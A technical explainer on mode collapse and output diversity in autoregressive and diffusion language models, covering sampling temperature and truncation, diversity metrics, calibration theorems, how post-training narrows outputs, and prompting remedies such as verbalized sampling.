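# Mode collapse and output diversity in autoregressive and diffusion language models

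## How the two kinds of model write text and how diversity is measured

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to texts and writes by sampling from those probabilities. It handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Most language models are autoregressive, which means they write one token at a time, left to right, and the probabilities for each token depend on the tokens before it. Diffusion language models start from a row of masks, which are placeholder tokens for missing text, and fill them in over several passes, not necessarily from left to right. The two most widely used open diffusion language models are LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, and Dream, with 7 billion.

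Language models often give the same few answers to prompts that have many acceptable ones, a failure known as mode collapse. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of the stories in a dataset written by GPT-4 begin with "Once upon a time", and that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when a user asks for a random city. Diffusion models have a reputation for producing more varied output than autoregressive models but following required formats less reliably. The extent to which their output is more varied depends on how tokens are sampled and how diversity is measured.

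### Writing from left to right

Let $c$ be a prompt and $x = (x^1, \dots, x^L)$ an answer of $L$ tokens. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole answer into one factor per token:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x^i \mid c, x^1, \dots, x^{i-1})$$

The rule is an identity, so any distribution over texts can take this form. Training adjusts the network until each factor gives high probability to the token that came next in the training text. To write, the program runs the network on the prompt, draws a first token from the resulting probabilities, appends it, and repeats. An answer of $L$ tokens takes $L$ forward passes through the network. If the program doesn't alter the probabilities, its outputs follow the model's distribution exactly, as Che, Haque and colleagues note in *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026).

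Users seldom leave them alone. The commonest adjustment is the temperature $T$, which replaces the probability $p(v)$ of each candidate token $v$ with

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_w p(w)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature $T = 0.5$ they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02; at $T = 2$ they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Truncation removes some candidates altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$, and min-p keeps every token with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. In the example, top-k with $k = 2$ and top-p with $p = 0.9$ both drop the third token and rescale the others to 0.67 and 0.33. An answer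 that begins with the third token will then never appear, however many samples the user draws.

### Filling in masks

Training a masked diffusion model begins with an ordinary text from the training data. The program draws a masking level $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and replaces each token, independently, with a mask with probability $t$. The network reads the damaged text, including whatever remains visible to the right of each gap, and outputs a probability distribution over tokens for every masked position. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA in this way on 2.3 trillion tokens. Their loss counts only the masked positions:

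$$\text{Loss}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean text, $x_t$ is the damaged text and $M$ is the set of masked positions. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over training texts, masking levels and random placements of the masks. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains that the weight $1/t$ compensates for the expected number of masks. A text of 100 tokens has about 10 masks at $t = 0.1$ and about 90 at $t = 0.9$, and multiplying by $1/t$ brings both counts to about 100.

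The loss is an upper bound on the average negative log-probability of the training text, so a lower loss guarantees the text a higher minimum probability. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that the loss is lowest when the network's output at each masked position equals the true distribution of the missing token given the visible ones. Because the masks are placed at random, training covers essentially every possible set of visible tokens, so one network learns all of these conditional distributions, including the left-to-right ones in the chain rule. To turn the model into an assistant, Nie and colleagues repeated this training on 4.5 million prompt-response pairs, masking only tokens in the responses.

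A masked diffusion model generates text by reversing the masking process. For an answer of up to 256 tokens, the program appends 256 masks to the prompt. Each pass evaluates the network once to get a distribution over tokens for every masked position. The program draws a token at each of these positions, commits some of them, meaning that it fixes them and later passes condition on them, and turns the rest back into masks. This repeats until no masks remain. With 64 passes, each pass commits four tokens on average. If the answer is shorter than 256 tokens, end-of-text tokens fill the remaining positions, and the program removes them.

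In the basic version of this loop, a step from masking level $t$ down to level $s$ randomly re-masks each drawn token with probability $s/t$. LLaDA usually keeps the most probable tokens instead, which greatly affects diversity.

Many systems also fill the text in blocks. They divide the answer into stretches of equal length, run the diffusion loop inside the first until it is complete, and then move right. Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, trained models for this procedure. Their version of the chain rule has one factor per block,

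$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \log p_\theta(x^b \mid x^{<b})$$

where $x^b$ is block number $b$, $x^{<b}$ is everything before it, and a diffusion process models each factor. Blocks let the answer grow to any length, and the program can store its intermediate results for finished blocks and reuse them. The price is rigidity, since every block must wait for the one before it, which, as *Set Diffusion* (2026) points out, restricts both parallel sampling and the filling of gaps at arbitrary places. LLaDA commonly runs in blocks of 32 tokens. Much of what the literature reports as diffusion sampling is therefore left-to-right at the scale of a sentence or two and free only within it.

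At a block size of one, the model can only write in autoregressive order. Arriola and colleagues found that the two training objectives are then equal in expectation, but their diffusion model reached a perplexity of at most 25.56 on a standard corpus, against 22.88 for the autoregressive model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. The gap came from noise in training, because on average only half the tokens were masked and contributed to the loss. When they masked every token, the diffusion model also reached 22.88.

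### When the order makes no difference

Suppose the network's conditional distributions are the exact conditionals of one joint distribution $P$ over texts. If the program commits one token per pass, draws it at temperature 1 without truncation, and picks the position without regard to which token it drew there, then every filling order produces texts with distribution $P$.

The proof takes a few lines. Write $\pi$ for the rule that picks the next position from the tokens already visible, and $\sigma$ for one particular order of filling. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, factorise the probability of writing $x$ by way of $\sigma$ into a part for positions and a part for tokens. With one token per pass and exact conditionals it reads

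$$p(x, \sigma) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} \pi(\sigma_i \mid x^{\sigma_{<i}}) \;\times\; \prod_{i=1}^{L} P(x^{\sigma_i} \mid x^{\sigma_{<i}})$$

By the chain rule, the product of the token probabilities equals $P(x)$ in any order. The products of the probabilities of choosing each position, summed over all orders, come to 1, because the rule always picks some position. So the total probability of writing $x$ is $P(x)$. Che and colleagues state this result for rules that adapt to the text as it fills up, and *Any-Order Flexible Length Masked Diffusion* (2025) proves a similar result for a variant in which the text's length can change.

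Suppose a model completes a drinks order with "black tea" (probability 0.5), "green tea" (0.3) or "black coffee" (0.2). If it fills in the first word first, it picks "black" with probability 0.7 and then "tea" with probability 5/7, so "black tea" has probability 0.5. If it fills in the second word first, it picks "tea" with probability 0.8 and then "black" with probability 5/8, which also gives 0.5. At temperature 0.5, the two orders give "black tea" different probabilities.

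| Sampling | black tea | green tea | black coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, either order | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Temperature 0.5, first word first | 73% | 16% | 12% |
| Temperature 0.5, second word first | 69% | 25% | 6% |

Sharpening changes the distribution the program samples from at each step, and that distribution depends on the order in which the words are drawn. Drawing both words in the same pass causes a different problem, called factorisation error. In this example, 6% of drink orders would be for "green coffee", a pair to which the model gives no probability.

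If an autoregressive model and a diffusion model both fit the same data perfectly and were sampled without altering their probabilities, their text would be equally diverse by every measure. Any difference must come from an imperfect fit, altered probabilities, the choice of which positions to fill, or drawing several tokens in one pass.

Real networks depart from the ideal. The conditional distributions a network learns may not be consistent with any single joint distribution, in which case the same trained network defines a different distribution for each filling rule. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) describes this problem in an older family of mask-filling networks. How much it matters for current models is uncertain. Che and colleagues tested LLaDA and Dream at temperature 1 with one token per pass, generating 120 short stories for each of 60 prompts about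 people's occupations. The main character was a woman about as often when positions were filled in random order as when the most confident positions were filled first. This suggests that the order matters little for that feature of a short text, but other features remain untested. Masked diffusion models also fit text less well. Turok and colleagues compared models of matched size, computation and training data on web text, and measured a perplexity of 17.54 for the autoregressive model and 21.86 for the masked diffusion model MDLM.

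Temperature may be the largest departure in practice. When Che and colleagues ran LLaDA at temperature 1, with two tokens per pass and a rule that ignores the drawn token, the stories scored 1.72 out of 5 for fluency on a scale starting at 1, and 87% of them contained Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. Their main experiments use a temperature of 0.5. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.6, and *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.8. At these lower temperatures, the order in which tokens are filled in can change the output, even with a perfect network.

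### Two collapses and two levels of diversity

Mode collapse is a narrowing of a single model's answers, whereas model collapse is a loss of rare content and quality across generations of models, each trained on text written by the previous one. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that indiscriminate training on model-written content causes irreversible defects of this second kind, beginning with the loss of the tails of the original distribution. The names are easy to confuse, and one fine-tuning study of mode collapse is listed under both. Its title is *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* on the ICLR conference site and *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* on the site of EleutherAI, a research group.

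Diversity also has two levels. Within-prompt diversity is how much repeated answers to one prompt differ. Corpus diversity is how much outputs differ across a whole set of prompts. A model that gives one fixed answer to each of a thousand different questions has no within-prompt diversity, but its corpus can still look diverse because the questions differ. A user who asks for ten story ideas needs within-prompt diversity, while someone generating a training set needs both.

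### Measures of diversity

Most measures count n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. Distinct-n is the simplest:

$$\text{Distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

Distinct-n falls as texts get longer, since common words recur. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) shows this effect using a score that adds up Distinct-1 to Distinct-4, for a maximum of 4. News articles averaging 452 words scored 2.64, while the first three sentences of the same kind of articles scored 3.04. Two models that write answers of different lengths are not comparable on this measure until their texts are trimmed to equal length.

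Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a machine translation metric. BLEU takes the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in a set of reference texts, usually for $n$ from 1 to 4, combines the shares by a geometric mean, and penalises texts that are too short. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) describes Self-BLEU as the average BLEU score when each generated text is compared with all the others as references. Lower values mean more diversity. Self-BLEU depends much less on length, but it measures only shared wording, so a paraphrase counts as new text.

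The entropy of n-grams uses their frequencies as well as their number. If $\hat{p}(g)$ is the share of n-gram $g$ among all those in the corpus, then

$$H_n = -\sum_g \hat{p}(g) \log \hat{p}(g)$$

A corpus that uses a few stock phrases very often has low entropy even if it contains many rare ones. Random characters have very high entropy, so a model's score can rise when its output breaks down into nonsense. Entropy also does not distinguish repetition within one text from repetition between texts.

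Semantic diversity is meant to capture differences of content. An embedding model, a network that turns a text into a vector so that similar meanings lie close together, maps each output to a vector of length 1. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Differences in Text Generated by Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, define

$$\text{Div} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,\langle \text{emb}(x), \text{emb}(x') \rangle$$

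where $x$ and $x'$ are independent outputs and the angle brackets give the cosine of the angle between their vectors. They draw $x$ and $x'$ from different prompts as well as the same one, so their figure describes corpus diversity; the same formula with the prompt held fixed gives the within-prompt kind. The result is only as good as the embedding, and embeddings can be blunt. In the comparison of news summaries in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, a related score barely moved between human and machine authors.

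These measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose two models are each asked four times which city to visit. Model A answers "Rome is my choice", "Definitely Italy's ancient capital", "The Colosseum's home city" and "Wherever popes usually live". Model B answers "I would visit Rome", "I would visit Cairo", "I would visit Lima" and "I would visit Tokyo". The last row of the table uses an idealised embedding that ignores wording and gives each city a vector at right angles to the others.

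| Measure | Model A | Model B | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 1.00 | 0.44 | A |
| Single-word entropy | 4.0 bits | 2.5 bits | A |
| Self-BLEU (words and pairs) | 0 | 0.71 | A |
| Semantic diversity | 0 | 0.75 | B |

Model A has collapsed onto a single city, yet it scores better on three of the four measures. Diversity measures also conflict on real models, though less severely. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten diffusion and ten autoregressive models on 1,000 web-text prompts, each at its default settings. On average, the diffusion models had lower entropy over three-token sequences but higher semantic diversity. Whether diffusion models count as "more diverse" can therefore depend on the measure, even for the same texts.

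For mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, researchers use Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. The standard estimator, which Ni and colleagues use, draws $n \geq k$ answers to a problem, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

$$\text{Pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

with the average taken over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With 10 answers of which 2 are correct, Pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or 0.78. The shortcut $1 - (1 - 0.2)^5$ gives 0.67 and is too low on average.

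Pass@k depends on both skill and variety, and the variety shows in how it grows with $k$. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half has a Pass@k of 0.5 for every $k$. A model that solves each problem half the time has the same Pass@1, but its Pass@8 is above 0.99. But ten copies of one correct proof score the same as ten different proofs, and a problem that no sample solves scores zero however varied the wrong answers are. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) therefore also counts the different answers to each question, including unsolved questions. Pass@k also favours methods that use more computation per sample, so Olausson and colleagues plot the pass rate against the total number of network evaluations.

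### Structural fidelity

Some outputs have to obey a form. JSON, for instance, is a text format for data records in which one missing bracket makes the whole record unreadable, and a schema may further require certain fields with certain types of value. Structural fidelity is how reliably a model's outputs obey such a form, and an output that does so is valid. In the notation of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, if $V$ is the set of valid outputs for a prompt $c$, then

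$$\text{Val}(p) = \sum_{y \in V} p(y \mid c)$$

In practice, researchers sample many outputs and report the share that a parser or schema checker accepts. Their definition lets $V$ be any set of acceptable answers. Structural fidelity is the case where acceptability depends only on form, so a record that gives a person's age as 430 can still be valid.

Raising the temperature increases diversity but lowers fidelity, because it spreads probability over broken outputs as well as unusual good ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore measure diversity only among valid outputs. They restrict the model's distribution to the set of valid outputs $V$, take its entropy $H$ in natural logarithms, and compute $e^{H}/|V|$. For example, suppose a prompt has four valid answers and the model gives them 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% of its valid probability. The entropy is 0.59, which is equivalent to 1.8 equally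 likely answers, so the model scores 0.45 out of 1. The calculation needs a complete list of valid answers, which is easy to write for a closed question but not for a story, so most experiments use n-grams, embeddings and Pass@k instead.

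## Why left-to-right models return to the same few outputs

An autoregressive model chooses hundreds of tokens in one answer, and a slight preference for some tokens at each step can leave very few distinct answers. Suppose an answer has 20 positions where two tokens are possible, one with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, regardless of the earlier tokens. That allows about a million different answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the more likely token from 80% to 94% at each position, which raises the probability of the single most likely answer from about 1% to about 30%.

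| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured token at each position | 80% | 94% |
| Single most likely answer | 1.2% | 30% |
| Chance that two answers are identical | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 10 |
| Equally likely answers with the same entropy | 22,000 | 88 |

The second row is $0.8^{20}$ and $0.941^{20}$. Any fixed loss of variety per choice compounds exponentially over the length of the answer.

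In real text the choices depend on each other, and early ones limit what can follow. The chain rule for entropy makes this precise:

$$H(\text{answer}) = H(\text{opening}) + H(\text{rest} \mid \text{opening})$$

If nearly every sample opens the same way, the first term is close to zero, and nearly all the variety has to come from continuations of that one opening. In *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), three samples from a prompt for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," all continued with a woman named Elara who vanished and whose side of the bed was cold. The same study used a different prompt to get a story about the last star in the universe going out. An autoregressive model can't produce that story after it has written the words about Elara, because it can't go back and change them.

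If most of a model's stories start with Elara, either the model's own distribution favours that name or the sampling rule has sharpened the distribution. Writing from left to right does not cause this, because with exact probabilities at temperature 1, every order of filling in the tokens gives the same distribution of texts.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole answers

Temperature acts on one token at a time and ignores what each token leads to, so it would be natural to blame collapse on that short-sightedness. The alternative is to sharpen whole answers. Raise the probability of every complete answer to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1 and rescale:

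$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

An exponent of 2 corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that low-temperature sampling produces this distribution, and they prove that it doesn't. The two methods weigh a candidate token $v$ differently. If $y$ runs over all the endings that could follow $v$, the weights are

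$$\text{token by token: } \Big(\sum_y p(v, y)\Big)^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad \text{whole answers: } \sum_y p(v, y)^{\alpha}$$

A token that leads to many improbable endings does well under the first rule and badly under the second.

Take a first token A with probability 0.6 and ten equally likely endings, and a first token B with probability 0.4 and only one ending. Each answer that starts with A has probability 0.06, so the B answer is the most likely single answer even though A is the more likely token. Squaring and rescaling gives these results:

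| Sampling | Starts with A | Starts with B | Equally likely answers with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 60% | 40% | 7.8 |
| Squared token by token | 69% | 31% | 9.1 |
| Squared over whole answers | 18% | 82% | 2.5 |

In this example, sharpening token by token makes the output slightly more varied, because it moves probability towards the token with more possible endings. Sharpening whole answers, which takes later tokens into account, puts 82% of the probability on a single text. The fact that temperature acts on one token at a time therefore cannot by itself explain mode collapse.

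Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, work out the exact gap. For two candidate tokens $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\text{odds of } a \text{ against } b \text{ (whole answers)}}{\text{odds of } a \text{ against } b \text{ (token by token)}} = e^{(1-\alpha)\,(H_\alpha(a) - H_\alpha(b))}$$

where $H_\alpha(a)$ is the Rényi entropy of the endings that follow $a$. Rényi entropy is a relative of ordinary entropy, and for $n$ equally likely endings it equals $\ln n$. In the example it is $\ln 10$ for A and zero for B, so the odds of A against B fall by a factor of ten, from 2.25 to 0.225. In the earlier example of 20 independent choices, both tokens at a position leave the same possibilities open, and the two methods agree.

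*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole-answer version as a target for diffusion sampling. The paper proves a result implying that this version has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same average log-probability, so no other method can make answers as probable with less loss of variety. Sampling from the whole-answer version takes a lot of compute, because the weight of each token depends on every possible ending. It matters here mainly because preference tuning can push a model towards it, as explained below.

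### Valid tokens in the wrong places

Temperature and truncation only rework the probabilities that the network outputs. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked what is wrong with those probabilities in the first place. Building on their measures of validity and diversity, they call a next token valid if at least one acceptable answer continues from it, and they define two properties that a good distribution would have:

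- Order calibration: every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one.
- Shape calibration: each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that begin that way.

When asked for a random digit, a shape-calibrated model gives each of the ten digits a 10% probability. Such a model is always order-calibrated too, but a model can rank its tokens perfectly and still put 95% of the probability on the digit 7.

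Order calibration matters because top-k, top-p and min-p all rank tokens and cut the list somewhere. If valid and invalid tokens are interleaved, every cutoff either drops valid tokens or keeps invalid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure these errors with precision, the share of retained tokens that are valid, and recall, the share of valid continuations that remain reachable.

To find out which tokens are valid, one study forced a model to take each candidate in turn, let it complete the text greedily, and had a judge model score the result from 1 to 10 for grammar, sense and overall quality. Texts scoring at least 9 counted as valid. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was choosing the next token of a short story that began with "In". Its top candidate was "2045", which led to a story about the last library and scored 10. The candidate ranked 208th produced the misspelling "Ineeded" and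 scored 7. The candidate ranked 35,007th was "Darth", which led to a story about a droid in Darth Vader's castle and scored 10. Any cutoff that keeps "Darth" would also keep the higher-ranked candidate that produced the misspelling.

Some of this interleaving may be measurement error. The judge's labels matched human labels on 80.9% of 100 texts, and a judge that errs on one text in five would wrongly label some entries "invalid" even in a perfectly ordered list. Greedy completion can also make a usable token look bad, although the curves hardly changed with ten sampled completions per token.

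The team repeated the procedure over three successive tokens, with ten random combinations of prompt and starting point. Even when they chose the best cutoff separately at each position, there was a trade-off between precision and recall, and it got worse with each token. Larger models in the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families did slightly better overall, but at a fixed precision of 80%, recall stayed low and did not rise steadily with size.

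These losses compound just as sharpened choices do. Precision over a whole answer is the product of the precisions at each step, and the same holds for recall. Write each loss as a negative logarithm, so that losses add. Call a position hard if keeping its precision loss at or below $\eta$ forces a recall loss of at least $\rho$. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that with $m$ hard positions, any cutoff rule whose answers are valid with probability at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

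$$\text{Recall} \le \exp\left(-\rho\left(m - \frac{-\ln(1-\delta)}{\eta}\right)\right)$$

whenever the inner bracket is positive. The proof is a matter of budgeting. High validity allows only a small total precision loss, so only a few hard positions can exceed $\eta$, and all the others must pay $\rho$.

For example, suppose that at each of 20 positions, keeping at least 95% of the retained tokens valid means losing at least 20% of the valid continuations. If 90% of complete answers must be valid, at most two positions can fall below 95%. With the other 18 at or above 95%, the model can produce at most $0.8^{18}$, or 1.8%, of the valid answers. The theorem assumes uniform sampling from the retained tokens. Real samplers draw improbable tokens less often, so keeping a few invalid tokens leads to fewer invalid answers than the theorem implies.

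To measure how much variety the cutoffs needlessly remove, the team built an oracle filter that keeps only tokens already labelled valid. They applied it to the first two tokens of each answer and let the model generate the rest normally. The other methods could use their best temperature and cutoff, provided at least 80% of outputs stayed valid.

| Method | Semantic diversity (higher is more diverse) | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) |
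|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter, first two tokens | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No filter | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Two tokens were enough to change the result, which fits the point about openings. The differences are somewhat uncertain because each semantic score varied by 0.11 to 0.15. The oracle also appears to have drawn evenly from its list of valid first tokens, so its gain probably came from both flattening the distribution and sorting it.

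### Why a higher temperature does not fix it

A model can rank every valid token above every invalid one and still assign the wrong probabilities. In the models that Banayeeanzade and colleagues examined, probability falls geometrically over the top-ranked tokens and then levels off into a long tail of tens of thousands of tokens. Even without the tail, the geometric fall keeps the valid tokens from being equally likely. If probability falls by a constant factor with each rank and only the first $v$ tokens are valid, then for 99% of samples to be valid, the first invalid token must be at most 1/100 as probable as the top token. For a random digit, the top-ranked digit would be at least 63 times as probable as the tenth.

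The second theorem turns this into a limit on diversity, which again multiplies over positions. For four random digits, the formula caps diversity at 46% of the maximum when 90% of answers must be valid, and at 10% when 99% must be. The team checked the effect on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct by computing the exact probability of every digit sequence of length two, three and four. The trade-off between validity and diversity was sharper for longer sequences, and sharper still when the digits also had to satisfy a limit on their sum.

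Raising the temperature does little good because of the distribution's tail. Each invalid token is very improbable, but there are many of them. For example, a favourite token might have probability 90%, nine other valid tokens 1% each, and 100,000 invalid tokens a combined 1%. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, which multiplies the smallest probabilities by the largest factors.

| Temperature | Favourite | Nine other valid tokens | Invalid tokens |
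|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 73% | 15% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 12% | 61% |
| 2 | 3% | 3% | 94% |

The share of the nine neglected tokens peaks at about 16% and then falls. Most of the probability that the favourite token loses goes to invalid tokens. An answer contains many such draws, and a single invalid token can ruin it.

In this made-up case, a cutoff after ten tokens would remove the tail and allow any temperature, but it is hard to know where to cut. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested a second oracle, which is given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they are, and keeps that many from the top of the list. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, this oracle reached full validity and full diversity. The model had therefore ranked the valid tokens first, and top-k, top-p and min-p failed only because they cut the list in the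 wrong place. Across four model families, the oracle also often came close to the ideal for unrestricted random digits, but it fell short for digits with a constrained sum, where the ranking itself was faulty.

The study covers 14 models, and its diagnosis is best supported on these small closed tasks, where validity can be checked without a judge. The study does not identify which stage of training causes the faults. Comparisons of models before and after tuning provide the useful evidence on that question.

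### What tuning does to a base model

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers usually turn it into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce example answers, and then preference tuning, which raises the probability of answers that people prefer. Many add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

Post-training can greatly reduce variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured this on Tulu 3, an open model family with a published checkpoint for each stage, by scoring the semantic diversity of generated poems from 0 to 100%. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 45.4%, which fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning.

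*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their official instruction-tuned versions across the Qwen2.5 series, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the Llama 3 series, from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and a judge model labelled features such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. These features varied more in stories from larger base models, but mostly varied less in stories from larger tuned models. Asking for several stories in the same conversation increased variety but did not close the gap between tuned and base models.

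After tuning, a model can prefer one answer so strongly that it still dominates at high temperatures. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts where every option should be equally likely, and the models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the gap in log-probability exceeded 14, or odds of more than 1.2 million to one. Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of more than about 1,100 to one.

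### The typicality account

Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace part of the collapse to the people who supply the preferences. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If annotators carry that habit into their ratings, the reward that a model learns from has two parts:

$$R(y) = Q(y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(y)$$

Here $R(y)$ is the reward for an answer $y$ to a given prompt, $Q(y)$ is the answer's real quality, and $p_{\text{base}}(y)$ is its probability under the base model, which stands in for how typical the text is. The weight $\alpha$ (not the exponent used earlier) measures the bias toward typical text. The test for this bias used 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Raters still found the more typical answer more helpful. The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model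 and 0.65 with another, both with an uncertainty of 0.07.

The next step is algebra. Preference tuning typically maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The best possible solution is proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$, and inserting the biased reward gives

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,Q(y)/\beta}$$

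When many answers are equally good, as with jokes or stories, the last factor is the same for all of them. This leaves the base model's distribution over whole answers, raised to a power greater than 1, which is the concentrated version of sharpening from the example with tokens A and B. Tomihari and Sato also prove that when a model's reward is its own log-probability, the optimum is the same power distribution, with exponent $1 + 1/\beta$.

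Raising the temperature after tuning does not reverse this. Suppose tuning squares the whole-answer probabilities in the A and B example, so that A falls from 60% to 18%. Sampling the tuned model at temperature 2 raises A only to 32%, because temperature acts on one token at a time and cannot restore the weight A lost by having many endings.

The account makes a persuasive case that bias in preference ratings reduces diversity, but a weak one about how much. The HelpSteer fit used log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so inserting 0.57 into the exponent would not predict how far a model will collapse. In the Tulu 3 measurements, diversity fell by 24.6 points before preference tuning began and by another 10 during it, so a bias in preference ratings cannot explain the earlier, larger drop.

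The training examples better explain this repetition. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that differed only in how many topics they covered (5, 14 or 48). Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. Models that fitted their fine-tuning data more closely were also less diverse, which may be why the larger tuned models did worse.

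On this reading, fine-tuning reproduces the variety of its data, whether high or low. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this with experiments in which some models began with more variety than the target data and others with less, and supervised fine-tuning moved both towards the target. Preference data is harder to correct, because collecting more of it does not remove a bias that the annotators share.

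Reinforcement learning on checkable problems can narrow a model too. Karan and Du compared a model trained this way with its base model, whose answers they drew approximately from the whole-answer power distribution. Their sampler repeatedly picks a random position, rewrites the text from there, and accepts or rejects the new version according to its probability. The base model nearly matched the trained one on single attempts at mathematics problems and did much better on Pass@k. Sharpening whole answers can therefore lower Pass@k less than reinforcement learning does, although Pass@k is only an indirect sign of variety.

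### Do different models give the same answers?

Developers who tune on similar data towards similar preferences might also end up with similar models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, with 50 answers per request at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8, where 1 means identical embeddings. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

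Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison, because answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, they found that 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so the shared prompt explains much of the original figure but not all of it. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, which would be the natural baseline.

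The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues said that answers from 25 models formed two clusters, one around rivers and the other around weavers. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* more cautiously describes two visible regions in a two-dimensional plot. In a repeat with 15 newer models, 80.5% of 750 answers used a river and 13.6% a weaver, fewer than used a sculptor or a pickpocket. Many rarer images, such as trains and glaciers, also appeared, some of them in answers that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, 85% used a river. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics tested.

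The criticism therefore undermines the claim that the models share just two ideas, but not the finding that their outputs concentrate strongly on one answer. The study mostly describes finished assistants and does not compare them with their base models, so it cannot show that preference tuning made them alike. It does offer a clue, because it collected 25 human ratings for each example and found that reward models, which stand in for human raters during tuning, match people less well on answers where individual tastes differ. Tuning with a reward that misses those differences does little to preserve answers that only some people like.

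### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. In Verbalized Sampling, the method Zhang, Yu and colleagues' paper is named after, the user asks the model for several answers at once, each with its probability. The most likely reply to a request for five coffee jokes with probabilities is a varied set, rather than the one joke that is most likely when the prompt asks for a single joke. In creative writing, the method raised semantic diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under direct prompting. On Tulu 3 after preference tuning, it kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, compared with less than a quarter under direct prompting. Larger models gained more.

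The tuned model evidently retains the variety. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out for the 50 US states were close to the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus, but when asked directly for a state, the model kept naming California and Texas.

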